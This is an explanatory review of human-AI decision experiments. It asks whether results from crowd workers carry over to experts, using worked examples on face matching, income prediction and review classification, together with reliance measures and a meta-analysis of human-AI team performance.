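# Do AI-assisted decision studies with crowd workers apply to experts?

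## What is an AI-assisted decision study, and who takes part?

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system gives advice on a case and a person makes the final decision. A radiologist may read a scan with software that flags possible tumours, a judge may see a computed risk score before setting bail, and a loan officer may see a model's estimate of whether an applicant will repay. Over the past decade, researchers in computer science and psychology have run many experiments on how people use such advice and whether it improves their decisions.

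Most of these experiments recruit crowd workers rather than domain experts such as radiologists, judges or loan officers. Crowd workers sign up on an online platform such as Prolific or Mechanical Turk and do short tasks for pay, usually without training in the task. Domain experts have that training, or long practice. Whether a finding about crowd workers also holds for domain experts is a question of external validity, which means whether a result found with one set of people, tasks and conditions holds for another.

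### One experiment from start to finish

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, studied the task of a border guard who compares a traveller with a passport photo. In the last of their three experiments, 86 Prolific users living in Germany looked at pairs of men's faces and pressed a key for "match" or "mismatch". The researchers took the pairs from two existing face databases, so they knew the right answer to every one. They also ran all the pairs through Facenet, an openly available face-recognition network, to get an AI-alone score, which was 92.5% correct.

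Each participant judged 120 pairs of faces in three blocks of 40. In one block they had no help. In another, they saw the AI's verdict beside the faces from the start. In the remaining block they answered alone first, and if their answer contradicted the AI's, they saw its verdict and answered again. The researchers rotated the pairs through the three conditions so that none had only easy pairs. They paid about £9 an hour, promised a bonus to the top tenth of performers, and included one obvious mismatch in each block (a man's face beside a woman's) to identify anyone who wasn't paying attention.

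In the block where participants gave a first answer before seeing the AI's objections, those first answers were right on about 89% of the pairs that the AI got right and about 74% of the pairs that it got wrong, or roughly 88% overall. After participants saw the objections, their final answers were right 93.2% of the time. In the block where the AI's verdict was on screen from the start, the reported error rates imply an accuracy of about 92.3%. Participants did significantly better in both of these blocks than in the block without advice, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the two.

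Researchers judge such results by two standards. Augmentation means that the human does better with AI advice than alone, and a rise from 88% to 93% clearly meets this standard. Complementarity, which some papers call synergy, means that the human and the AI together do better than either does alone. In the block with a first answer, they averaged 93.2% together and the AI averaged 92.5% alone, which narrowly meets the second standard. But the difference is about a quarter of one face pair in a block of forty, and Kokje and colleagues call it marginal.

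An experiment can show large augmentation even when complementarity is impossible. In *Thinking Twice*, Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026) gave 130 Prolific participants two well-known puzzles that tempt people into a wrong first answer. Participants got 33% right without help, 49% with prepared ChatGPT prompts available from the outset, and 67% when they could try the puzzles themselves before the prompts became available. ChatGPT's answers were always correct, so a participant who copied them would have scored 100%. In *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Steyvers and Kumar (2023) point out that many studies show augmentation because the AI is more accurate than the participants, who would score higher by always following it. It is then hard to say why a human should make the decision, legal and ethical reasons aside.

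Researchers use two more terms for kinds of error that averages hide. Over-reliance is accepting wrong AI advice, such as pressing "match" when the AI says that photos of two different men match. Under-reliance is rejecting correct advice, such as insisting that two photos show the same man when the AI correctly calls them a mismatch. When advice was on screen from the start, Kokje and colleagues counted over-reliance in 2.12% of all decisions and under-reliance in 5.58%. Under-reliance was more common overall because the AI was wrong on only three pairs in forty. Participants accepted about 28% of the wrong advice they saw and rejected about 6% of the right advice. In the puzzle experiment, over-reliance could not occur because none of the advice was wrong.

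### With or without a first answer

The two ways of showing advice in the face-matching study correspond to the two standard designs in the field. In a concurrent design the advice is there from the moment the case appears. In a sequential design the person answers, sees the advice and may then revise. Psychologists know the sequential version as the judge-advisor system, after older research on how people take advice from one another, and *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) uses the labels "AI-first" and "human-first" for the same pair. (Kokje and colleagues used a variant of the sequential design, since they showed the advice only after a disagreement.)

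A trial in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) follows the usual sequential design. The participant reads a profile of a person, makes a yes-or-no prediction and rates their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then see the AI's prediction with a plain-language explanation, and must pick out the features the AI highlighted to show that they read the explanation. Finally, they predict and rate their confidence again.

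When participants answer before seeing the AI's advice, researchers can compare the same person's answers to the same case before and after the advice. The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight possible combinations. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review by Raees and Papangelis (2026) of how researchers measure reliance on AI, sets out all eight. A concurrent study collects no first answer, so it can distinguish only four. When the AI and the participant are both wrong, a concurrent study cannot show whether the AI misled the participant or whether they would have made the same mistake unaided. It also cannot count changes of mind. Finer measures such as RAIR and RSR, which track how often people switch to right advice and hold out against wrong advice, require the first answer.

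A concurrent study can still measure whether advice raises accuracy, provided that some participants, or some blocks of trials, get no advice. It can also measure how often people's final answers match the AI's. It may be closer to practice, because when software marks a scan before the doctor opens it, nobody records what the doctor would have said alone.

The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. In the face-matching data, if over-reliance means giving in to wrong advice that the participant has seen, it fell from 2.12% of decisions in the concurrent block to 0.9% in the block where participants answered first. But in a further 1.92% of decisions in that block, the participant's first answer was wrong in the same way as the AI's, so no disagreement arose and no advice appeared. With those decisions included, participants shared the AI's mistake in 2.82% of decisions, more often than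 in the concurrent block. Raees and Papangelis find the same ambiguity across the literature. On what they call the traditional view, any wrong final answer that follows wrong advice counts as over-reliance, whatever the person thought beforehand, while the formula in their own appendix counts only right first answers that turned wrong.

Asking for a first answer may also change the behaviour under study. Someone who has committed to a view may think harder about the case, or may become less willing to change their mind. *Decoding AI's Nudge* (2024) describes a possible trade-off, with less over-reliance but more under-reliance. The evidence on accuracy is mixed. In the puzzle experiment, the group with a first attempt did much better than the group without one, but there were only two puzzles and the first attempt was optional, so this is weak evidence for a general rule. The face-matching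 study found no significant difference, and Steyvers and Kumar report both kinds of result from earlier work. Results from a sequential study, where people have just had to think for themselves, may therefore not apply when the same people see the advice first.

### Who the participants are

Raees and Papangelis give the most recent count of who takes part. They searched two research databases for peer-reviewed experiments published since 2018 that tested whether people rely on AI advice when it is right and resist it when it is wrong. They excluded experiments that measured this only with questionnaires and not through behaviour. Of 729 search results, 22 papers qualified, most of them published between 2023 and 2025. Twenty of the 22 used novices, defined as lay people or crowd workers. Twenty used a sequential design and four used a concurrent one, with some using both. The average study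 had about 309 participants, though sizes varied widely. Tasks included classifying birds, solving mazes, approving loans and predicting whether a defendant would reoffend. About half of the papers listed lay participants, or tasks remote from what participants knew, as a limitation.

The count covers only twenty-two papers, and the criteria exclude clinical studies that report accuracy without measuring reliance. It therefore describes one research tradition, mostly in human-computer interaction. Many of the terms used to discuss reliance on AI come from that tradition.

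An older and broader survey, *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021), found much the same pattern. It covered more than 80 papers, largely from conferences held between 2018 and 2021. Many of the tasks called for expertise, yet experts were "seldom the subjects of study". According to the survey, researchers often chose tasks for which data was already available. Predicting reoffending was popular because records of American defendants, such as the COMPAS dataset, were public, while hiring got little attention, despite similar public concern about AI, because few datasets existed. Other researchers invented tasks, such as choosing medicines for aliens. Nobody is an expert on alien medicine, so lay participants start with equal knowledge and the experimenter controls everything they know about the task. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that invented tasks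 are convenient but warn that the results may not hold for real applications.

In seven of the 22 studies in the later review, the AI was simulated as well. The researchers wrote the advice themselves and presented it as a machine's. This lets them set exactly how often the AI is right, such as 70% of the time, or have it make one particular kind of error. Steyvers and Kumar object that the method leaves out the correlation, to some degree, between real systems' answers and people's. For example, the face-matching study used a real network, and participants did worse on the pairs that the network got wrong. If a simulated AI's mistakes fall at random, they won't be concentrated on the cases people find hard, so they might be easier to catch.

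### Why researchers use crowds

Lai and colleagues attribute the use of lay participants to "pragmatic reasons" without specifying them. These probably include cost and convenience. At the £9 an hour that Kokje and colleagues paid, an hour from each of 309 people costs about £2,800 before platform fees. Participants work at home at any time of day, so hospitals don't have to rearrange rotas, and a study can fill up within days.

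Sample size matters especially in studies of over-reliance, because people can over-rely only when the AI is wrong, and a good AI is seldom wrong. In the face-matching experiment, the AI gave three wrong verdicts in each block, so the 86 participants made 258 decisions per condition in which they could over-rely. Ten radiologists in a hypothetical study with a similar schedule would make 30. Kokje and colleagues suspected that even their earlier experiment, with 80 participants, had too few wrong-advice trials to detect a difference. Researchers can make the AI err more often to get more of these trials, but participants then work with a worse AI than they would in practice.

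Experts' time is scarce, which limits the studies that recruit them. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) compared seven AI interfaces for treatment decisions in intensive care. Each participant made four decisions, three of them with an AI interface. Testing every interface on every patient would have left too few decisions for each combination, so the study used each interface on only two patient cases and collected five or six decisions per case per interface. The face-matching study had about 29 decisions per face pair in each condition. Access to experts can also depend on a single employer. According to its acknowledgements, *Who Goes First?* (2022), a study of clinical imaging, would not have been possible without the veterinary radiologists of one company, Antech Imaging Services.

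Crowd workers may be a reasonable sample of the eventual users if those users are members of the public. Researchers can also sensibly use them to check whether an interface confuses people before taking it to a hospital. It is harder to use a study of untrained people on a borrowed task to predict how doctors or judges will behave. Lai and colleagues say it is unclear whether such results would carry over, because people may rely more on the AI from the start when they find a task hard. Findings from those tasks may therefore not apply where the human outperforms the AI, and vice versa.

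The participants in the face-matching study were somewhat less accurate than their AI, and the puzzle-solvers were far less accurate than theirs. A trained face examiner, or someone who had seen both puzzles before, would have had a different performance profile, meaning how often a person is right, on which cases, what kinds of errors they make, and how well-founded their confidence is. Such a person might have gained less from the same advice, done worse because of it, or caught the errors that the crowd workers missed. Every finding in this literature therefore raises the question of whether it depends on who the participants were and, if so, on which of their characteristics.

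## What is a performance profile, and why can it reverse a result?

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, argued that findings about AI advice are hard to generalise when researchers neither describe nor control for the human's "performance profile" and how it differs from the AI's. If two groups have different profiles, using an AI's advice in exactly the same way can improve one group's results and worsen the other's.

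### The parts of a profile

The accuracy gap is the accuracy of the unaided human minus that of the AI alone on the same cases. A negative gap means the AI is more accurate. The gap was about −4.5 points in the face-matching study and −67 points in the puzzle experiment.

Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but a yes/no task has two kinds. A false positive is a "yes" when the right answer is "no", such as an alarm over a healthy scan. A false negative is a "no" when the right answer is "yes", such as a missed tumour. Suppose two readers check the same 100 scans, half of which show a tumour. One reader misses 20 tumours and raises no false alarms, which is a false-negative rate of 40% and a false-positive rate of zero. The other finds every tumour but raises 20 false alarms, which reverses the two rates. Both readers are 80% accurate, but they make their mistakes on different scans.

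*Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether this matters in practice with volunteers on Stall Catchers, an online project in which people watch clips of blood vessels in mouse brains and decide whether the blood is flowing or has stalled. The volunteers got advice from one of three simulated AIs. All three were equally accurate but made different mixes of errors, so the accuracy gap alone could not show which one would suit the volunteers. People on the platform were better at recognising flowing vessels than stalled ones. An AI that rarely missed a stall but raised more false alarms therefore suited them, because they could spot the false alarms and reject them.

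Error overlap is the share of cases that the human and the AI both get wrong. Neither can correct the other on these cases. The two invented readers have no error overlap, so each could in principle correct every mistake the other makes.

The last part of the profile is calibration, or how well a person's confidence matches their accuracy. A perfectly calibrated person is right on 70% of the answers they feel 70% sure of. Calibration matters because people have to decide when to defer to the AI, and their own confidence is one of the few clues they have. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), participants were more often right when they felt more confident, with a correlation of 0.48 within individuals. Their confidence was a useful signal, but the correlation can't rule out general overconfidence, because someone who overrates every answer by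 20 points could still show the same correlation.

### The four cells

For a yes/no task, most of the profile fits into a table with four cells. The cells show the share of cases where the unaided human and the AI are both right, only the human is right, only the AI is right, or both are wrong.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Human right** | p11 | p10 |
| **Human wrong** | p01 | p00 |

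The human's accuracy is p11 + p10 and the AI's is p11 + p01, so the accuracy gap is p10 − p01. The error overlap is p00. Researchers who want to separate false positives from false negatives can make one table for cases where the right answer is "yes" and another for cases where it is "no".

Once a person has seen the advice, the result depends on how they handle disagreement with it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) proposed two measures of this in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases where the human switches to the right answer, out of those where the human was first wrong and the AI right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share where the human keeps the right answer, out of those where the human was first right and the AI wrong. Both run from 0 to 1, and a person who scored 1 on both would handle every such disagreement correctly.

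Schemmer and colleagues left out cases where the human and the AI agree from the start. If someone answers "fake", gets the same answer from the AI and sticks with it, an observer can't tell whether they relied on the AI or on themselves. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also leaves these cases out. However, the two measures are not a settled standard, and Raees and Papangelis note that research on their validity across domains is limited.

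Final accuracy follows from the table and these two rates. Where both parties are right, the person keeps the answer and all of p11 counts. Where only the human is right, they hold on to the answer at the rate RSR. Where only the AI is right, they switch at the rate RAIR. Where both are wrong they agree on the wrong answer, since a yes/no task has only one, and nothing counts. So:

**final accuracy = p11 + RSR × p10 + RAIR × p01**

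The published figures from the face-matching study fill in the cells for real people. The human and the AI were both right on about 82% of pairs, only the human on 5.5%, only the AI on 10% and neither on 2%. Participants gave up a right answer in 0.9% of all decisions, which makes RSR about 0.84. Their final accuracy of 93.2% implies a RAIR of about 0.6, so they were better at resisting bad advice than at taking good advice.

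### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that people keep an answer when the AI agrees with it. The face-matching study guaranteed this by showing the AI's verdict only when it disagreed with the person's answer. In other studies, people may occasionally change an answer after the AI agrees with it. The formula is also harder to apply to tasks with more than two options, because the human and the AI can give different wrong answers.

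It also treats RAIR and RSR as fixed, so a novice and an expert react to disagreement at the same rates. This is a simplification, because Inkpen and colleagues found that highly proficient users could generally tell when to follow the AI. Holding the rates fixed is still useful because any reversal must then come from the table, that is, from who was right on which cases.

The experiment by Schemmer and colleagues offers a rough check of the formula. They asked 200 Prolific users to sort hotel reviews into genuine and fake, with advice from an AI that was 86% accurate in general. The researchers chose the reviews so that half of the AI's advice was wrong. Participants who saw only the advice had a RAIR of about 0.30 and an RSR of 0.72, and their accuracy fell from 55.5% to 53.9%. Participants who also saw which words had influenced the AI had a RAIR of 0.39 and an RSR of 0.69, and their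 accuracy rose from 53.9% to 56.3%. If the participants' errors were independent of the AI's, the formula predicts a loss of 1.2 points for the first group and a gain of 0.7 points for the second. Both predictions are in the right direction, but the actual gain was larger, at about 2.5 points.

### How the same advice helps novices and harms experts

Two hypothetical groups use the same AI, which is right 80% of the time. On their own, the novices are right 55% of the time and the experts 85%. Both groups have a RAIR of 0.7 and an RSR of 0.5, so they accept 70% of the advice that would correct them and reject half of the advice that would mislead them.

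| | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Both right (p11) | 46% | 70% |
| Only the human right (p10) | 9% | 15% |
| Only the AI right (p01) | 34% | 10% |
| Both wrong (p00) | 11% | 5% |
| Human alone | 55% | 85% |
| Human with advice | 74.3% | 84.5% |
| Change | +19.3 points | −0.5 points |

The novices gain because the AI can correct many of their errors. Switching to right advice adds 23.8 points to their accuracy (0.7 × 34), and switching to wrong advice subtracts 4.5 (0.5 × 9). The experts gain only 7 points (0.7 × 10), because they were already right on most of the cases that the AI gets right, and they lose 7.5 (0.5 × 15). An experiment on the novices would show a large benefit, but a hospital or court that adopted the AI because of that result would make its experts slightly less accurate.

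In general, people with advice do better than they would alone when what they gain by switching exceeds what they lose by giving in:

**RAIR × p01 > (1 − RSR) × p10**

They do better than the AI alone when the AI's mistakes that they correct outnumber the right answers that they refuse:

**RSR × p10 > (1 − RAIR) × p01**

With the AI's advice, the novices do better than they would alone but worse than the AI. They gain 4.5 points by correcting its mistakes and lose 10.2 by rejecting its right answers, so they end up 5.7 points below it. The experts do better than the AI but not better than they would alone. Neither group achieves complementarity, which means outperforming both the AI and the unaided person. At these reliance rates, complementarity requires p10 to be between 0.6 and 1.4 times p01. The ratio is 1.5 for the experts and about 0.26 for the novices.

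That range exists only because RAIR and RSR add up to more than 1. The rate at which people accept advice that would mislead them is 1 − RSR. If RAIR and RSR add up to exactly 1, this rate equals RAIR, so people accept bad advice as readily as good. Their final accuracy is then a weighted average of their own accuracy and the AI's, which can't exceed the better of the two. The hotel-review participants who saw only the advice were close to this case, with a sum of 1.01.

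Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, reached a similar conclusion for the concurrent design. In their model, an override reverses the AI's verdict. If the AI is right 70% of the time, someone who follows 70% of its advice at random will be right only 58% of the time on average. They also showed that a person who overrides too often cannot beat a good AI. If the AI is right on 90% of cases and the person overrides it on more than 20% of them, at least half of the overrides must be mistakes, however skilled the person is.

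People can therefore fall short because they follow the AI too much or too little overall, or because they can't tell its good advice from bad. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) gives a method for separating these two losses. The distinction matters for designers because a general warning about the AI's error rate might correct the overall level of reliance but wouldn't help anyone tell which advice is wrong.

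Depending on the four cells, the same change to the interface can also help one group and hurt the other. Suppose an explanation makes the AI more persuasive whether or not the AI is right, raising RAIR from 0.7 to 0.8 and lowering RSR from 0.5 to 0.4. The invented novices gain another 2.5 points, while the experts lose another half point. A researcher who tested only novices would conclude that explanations improve decisions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR compared with explanations that listed only the features behind the AI's answer, but lowered RSR compared with no explanation. The estimates were imprecise, with the rise in RAIR anywhere from 0.3% to 32.9%.

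### Equal accuracy is not enough

Whether an AI and a human of equal accuracy make a good team depends on how much their errors overlap. When both are wrong about a case, the human can't reach the right answer just by judging well whether to follow the advice. Final accuracy therefore can't exceed 1 − p00, where p00 is the proportion of cases that both get wrong.

If a human and an AI are each right 80% of the time and make exactly the same mistakes, both are wrong on 20% of cases (p00), so the ceiling is 80%. They never disagree, so the AI's advice changes nothing. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 4% of cases (20% of 20%), and the ceiling is 96%.

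People rarely get near the ceiling. With a RAIR of 0.7 and an RSR of 0.5, the pair with independent errors reaches 83.2%. If both parties' accuracies stay the same, removing one percentage point of overlap raises the final accuracy by RAIR + RSR − 1 points, or 0.2 points here. Less overlap creates more disagreements, which help only to the extent that people resolve them well.

### Zhang, Liao and Bellamy's income experiment

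Zhang and colleagues wanted to know whether people make better decisions when they can see the AI's confidence. They suspected that many earlier studies couldn't answer this because the AI far outperformed the participants, so anything that raised trust in it would also raise accuracy. So they tried to build a task on which people and the AI would perform about equally well.

The researchers recruited 72 Mechanical Turk workers to predict whether a person in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight attributes of each person, such as age, occupation and marital status. Since crowd workers were unlikely to know much about how these relate to income, the researchers also showed how many people out of ten with each attribute earned more than $50,000, and gave everyone 20 practice cases with feedback. In each of the 40 cases that followed, participants made their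 own prediction, received information from the AI, and then chose between their own answer and the AI's. They earned 5 cents for a right answer and lost 2 cents for a wrong one.

Some participants saw the AI's confidence, stated as "correct N times out of 10" on similar people. Some saw the AI's prediction, while the others had to decide whether to hand the case to the AI without seeing its prediction. Some worked with an AI that lacked marital status, the most important attribute, and knew that they had this information and the AI didn't. Combining these three variations gave eight conditions with nine people in each.

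The AI was 84% accurate on ordinary cases. The researchers picked equal numbers of cases from each level of AI confidence, so the study included more hard cases than usual, and the AI was 75% accurate on the selected cases. Participants were 65% accurate on their own.

When people were shown the AI's confidence, they chose its answer more often if that confidence was above 80%, and seemed to choose it slightly less often if it was below 60%. Without the display, they followed the AI at about the same rate whatever its confidence. The display therefore improved what Zhang and colleagues call trust calibration, meaning that people trusted the AI more when more trust was warranted. This happened even when participants had to decide whether to delegate without seeing the AI's answer.

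However, final accuracy did not improve significantly. Zhang and colleagues had expected people to beat the AI on cases where its confidence was low, but participants did not. The researchers suggest that this was because cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for participants. Participants were less accurate than the AI at every level of its confidence. They rightly relied on themselves more when its confidence was low, but their own answers were no better. They also rightly followed the AI when its confidence was high, but by then they mostly agreed with it already.

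The participants' training may have contributed to this. The figures beside each attribute came from the same data that trained the AI, so participants were learning a simpler version of the same patterns. Even showing participants someone's marital status when the AI didn't have it made no significant difference, possibly because one attribute was too small an advantage. A second experiment replaced the confidence score with a chart of how each attribute had contributed to the prediction. The chart improved neither trust calibration nor accuracy, but only nine people took part. The main experiment had only nine people per condition, so it too could have missed a modest effect on accuracy.

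Zhang and colleagues clarify where their results apply by comparing them with a 2019 study by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, in which an AI was 87% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews and people were only 51% accurate. Explanations raised joint accuracy in that study, but they made people accept the AI's answers more often whether those answers were right or wrong. When the AI is so much more accurate than people, accepting its answers indiscriminately improves joint accuracy, just as the persuasive explanation helped the invented novices. Zhang and colleagues conclude that researchers may need to examine how far human and AI errors align, as well as overall accuracy.

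The researchers acknowledge that their participants weren't experts in predicting income, and that real experts would have been extremely expensive. They defend lay people as a proxy for studying general patterns of behaviour. But they also expect better-calibrated trust to improve accuracy more when the human knows things the AI doesn't, and they leave that for others to test. A specialist who has examined the patient has such knowledge, whereas a crowd worker reading eight attributes does not. On this view, the finding that people respond to displayed confidence might well carry over to experts, but the lack of any effect on accuracy might not.

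### Why Bansal and colleagues matched the human and the AI

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found the same weakness across the research on AI explanations. They collected earlier studies in which explanations had improved people's decisions, in tasks from predicting house prices to spotting patients at risk of low blood oxygen. In nearly all of them, the AI alone would have done better than the human and AI together. They included the income experiment, for which they gave accuracies of 65% for the participants, 75% for the AI and 73% for the two together. They considered a ten-point gap between human and AI accuracy borderline "comparable" at best.

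Bansal and colleagues give two reasons why a wide gap in accuracy between human and AI makes complementarity hard to find. A much stronger AI leaves little room for improvement, and its errors are more likely to be on cases the human also gets wrong. A weaker partner can still contribute if the two make independent errors, but the effect is harder to observe. The researchers therefore started with partners of similar accuracy, the most favourable setting, reasoning that if explanations did not help there, they would be even less likely to produce complementarity between unequal partners.

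They chose three tasks that need little specialist knowledge: judging whether a beer review was positive or negative, doing the same for Amazon book reviews, and answering logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. In pilots, they measured how well crowd workers did alone, then selected questions on which the AI did about as well. Unaided workers scored 87% on beer, 85% on books and 67% on the LSAT, against 84%, 84% and 65% for the AI. In the main study, around 100 Mechanical Turk workers took part in each condition. Workers judging reviews earned an extra bonus only if their accuracy was above 90%, so they couldn't get it by copying the AI.

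Every group with AI advice achieved complementarity. On beer reviews, people who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were 89% accurate, compared with 84% for the AI and 82% for unaided workers in the main study. Relative to unaided workers, accuracy was 20.1% higher on the LSAT but only 2.2% higher on book reviews.

The researchers tried highlighting the words behind the AI's answer, highlighting evidence for both answers, switching between the two depending on the AI's confidence, and showing explanations written by a person. None did significantly better than showing the confidence score alone. On beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining only the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. When the human and AI are equally accurate, p01 and p10 are equal, so a gain in one cell and a similar loss in the other cancel out. In the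 studies with a much stronger AI, p01 was far larger than p10, so the same extra persuasion looked like a benefit.

The book reviews are a real example of equal accuracy without much complementarity. Few of them were easy for the AI but hard for people, so the AI could add little. Bansal and colleagues attribute the small gain to human and AI errors overlapping more than in the other tasks. But they also report that most people were right about most of the reviews the AI got wrong, which is hard to reconcile with a high overlap. Participants may have noticed how little the AI added. Of those whose comments the researchers analysed, 30% said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% on the LSAT. This is another sign that reliance rates depend on people's experience of the AI and aren't a fixed trait.

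The contrast with the income experiment fits the idea that overlap matters. In both studies people could see when the AI was unsure, but participants judging beer reviews could often solve those cases themselves, while participants predicting incomes could not. The comparison is only suggestive, because the tasks differed in many other ways and Bansal and colleagues had no condition that gave advice without a confidence score.

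Bansal and colleagues matched the accuracies, which made the gap between crowd workers and the AI closer to the gap between a professional and a comparable tool. Matching did not give the workers a professional's error pattern or calibration. Bansal and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for expert users in high-stakes fields such as medical diagnosis, and that the value of explanations may depend on expertise. They suggest testing this by recruiting lay people and experts for the same task.

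## Does a person's skill relative to the AI predict whether advice helps?

On average, a person's skill relative to the AI predicts whether advice helps. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that when people were better than the AI, the two together usually did better than either alone. When the AI was better, people with advice usually did worse than the AI alone. But the experiments used different tasks, so something other than skill may explain the pattern. Comparing people of different skill on the same task gives better evidence.

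### What 106 experiments show

Vaccaro and colleagues searched three databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They kept only those that reported how well the human alone, the AI alone and the two together performed. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, and these contained 106 experiments. Many experiments had several conditions, such as advice with and without an explanation, so the analysis had 370 comparisons.

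For each comparison, the researchers subtracted the average score of the human alone or the AI alone, whichever was higher, from the average score of the two together. They divided the difference by the standard deviation of the scores to get Hedges' g, which puts accuracy in one study and quality ratings in another on the same scale. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of −0.23 is a loss of about 2.3 points. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

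On average, people with AI advice did worse than the stronger of the human or the AI alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), so there was no complementarity on average. They did much better than people without advice (g = 0.64), but that figure may be too high, because the researchers found signs that studies showing this improvement were more likely to be published. They found no such signs for complementarity.

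The results look very different once they are split by who did better alone:

| | AI better alone | Human better alone |
|---|---|---|
| Number of comparisons | 249 | 121 |
| Together, against the better of the two | −0.54 | +0.46 |
| Together, against the human alone | +0.74 | +0.40 |

(When the human is better alone, both rows measure the same thing. The two figures differ slightly because they come from separate statistical models.)

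The overall average therefore depends on which studies researchers ran. The AI outperformed the human in two-thirds of the comparisons. If the human had outperformed the AI in two-thirds instead, the same two estimates would average to a gain of about 0.13.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the split with an experiment by Ángel Cabrera, Adam Perer and Jason Hong, who gave crowd workers from the same pool several tasks with the same interface and an equally accurate AI. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was 73% accurate, people alone 55%, and people with its advice 69%. When it was classifying bird photographs, the AI was again 73% accurate, but people alone were 81% accurate, and 90% with advice. The people who beat the AI on birds were crowd workers, so a person can outperform an AI without being a domain expert. This is true even though MIT Sloan's *When humans and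 AI work best together*, an article about the findings, describes bird classification as a task that needs specialised expertise.

### Experts and crowd workers in the same data

The preprint, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), has a supplement that divides the results by type of participant. The estimate was −0.23 for experts and also −0.23 for non-experts, with intervals of −0.51 to 0.04 and −0.42 to −0.04. It was −0.29 for crowd workers and −0.14 for everyone else, which was not a significant difference. (The supplement lists 235 comparisons for experts and 135 for non-experts. These labels may be the wrong way round, since 164 comparisons involved crowd workers.)

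Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of participant type, explanations or displays of AI confidence, and suggest that researchers may wish to pay less attention to all three. For participant type, this goes further than the evidence. The intervals are wide enough to allow for a moderate difference between experts and non-experts. The two groups could also have the same average for different reasons, because some experts work with an AI that outperforms them, while some crowd workers, like those judging birds, outperform theirs. Researchers would have to compare experts and crowd workers with the same accuracy gap between person and AI to find out whether expertise itself matters. Vaccaro and colleagues say they had too few studies to detect interactions between the factors they examined.

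### Does skill explain the split?

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This may be true, but much of the pattern would appear even if skill didn't improve that judgment.

People who accept bad advice as readily as good end up with accuracy between their own and the AI's. If the AI is better, they do better than they would alone but worse than the AI, as the participants judging hotel reviews did. The losses in studies where the AI was more accurate than people are therefore weak evidence of how well people judged the advice. Vaccaro and colleagues first called an improvement over the person alone "weak synergy". One referee remarked, in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, that a strong AI improving a weaker person's performance is no more "synergy" than using Google or Word. The result was later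 renamed "augmentation".

Indiscriminate reliance can't explain the gains in the studies where people working alone outperformed the AI, though, because it would have lowered their performance towards the AI's. These participants must have accepted good advice more readily than bad.

Even so, they need not have been better judges of advice than the people in the other studies. Suppose everyone, whatever their skill, switched to the AI's answer in 40% of the cases where only the AI was right (RAIR) and kept their own in 80% of the cases where only they were right (RSR). By the accuracy formula, they would be more accurate with advice than either they or the AI would be alone when the second kind of case was between 0.75 and 2 times as common as the first. In most of that range, the person is more accurate than the AI. A general tendency to keep one's own answer would therefore produce a similar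 split even if everyone judged advice equally well. Participants in both the face-matching study and Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review study showed this tendency, as they kept their own correct answers at a higher rate than they switched to the AI's correct answers.

Participants seem to have handled disagreements with the AI better on the birds than on the hotel reviews. If human and AI errors were independent in both tasks, any fixed pair of rates that gives 69% accuracy on the hotel reviews would give at most 87% on the birds, but participants reached 90%. This could be due to the task, because someone who disagrees with the AI about a bird can check the beak or the markings in the photograph again, while rereading a hotel review may not reveal whether its writer ever stayed there.

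Differences between tasks complicate this comparison. On tasks with purely numerical data, people with advice did far worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (−1.08), while on tasks with images they did about as well (0.07). Yes/no tasks showed a loss (−0.53), but tasks with more categories showed a small, non-significant gain. If AIs tend to be better at yes/no predictions from numerical data and people at judging images, the apparent effect of relative skill is partly an effect of the task. Results also varied widely among the studies where the AI was ahead, and the researchers estimate that only about 2% of that variation was sampling error. Relative skill therefore predicts the average result of many studies better than the result of any single study.

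People who are less accurate than an AI can sometimes still achieve complementarity with it. The preprint describes an image-classification experiment by Hemmer and colleagues (2023) in which people were 67% accurate and the AI 75%. The AI also estimated how likely a person was to classify each image correctly. It classified the images on which it was more confident in itself than in the person, and passed on the rest. Together they were 84% accurate. The people knew things that the AI didn't, and they didn't have to judge when to trust it. This is a single experiment, but it suggests that some of the losses elsewhere came from leaving the weaker party to decide whose answer to use.

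Another referee questioned the use of average accuracy as the measure. Hospitals and courts often keep a person involved to catch rare but serious errors, which may barely affect the average. A doctor who slightly lowers an AI's average accuracy could still be worth having if she prevents its worst mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues accept the point and recommend measures that account for how much harm different errors do.

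### Did participants have a chance to learn?

People may also need experience with an AI before they can tell whether it is better than they are. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) examines how often participants in the same 74 studies could get that experience. The typical study had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 studies gave such feedback in any condition.

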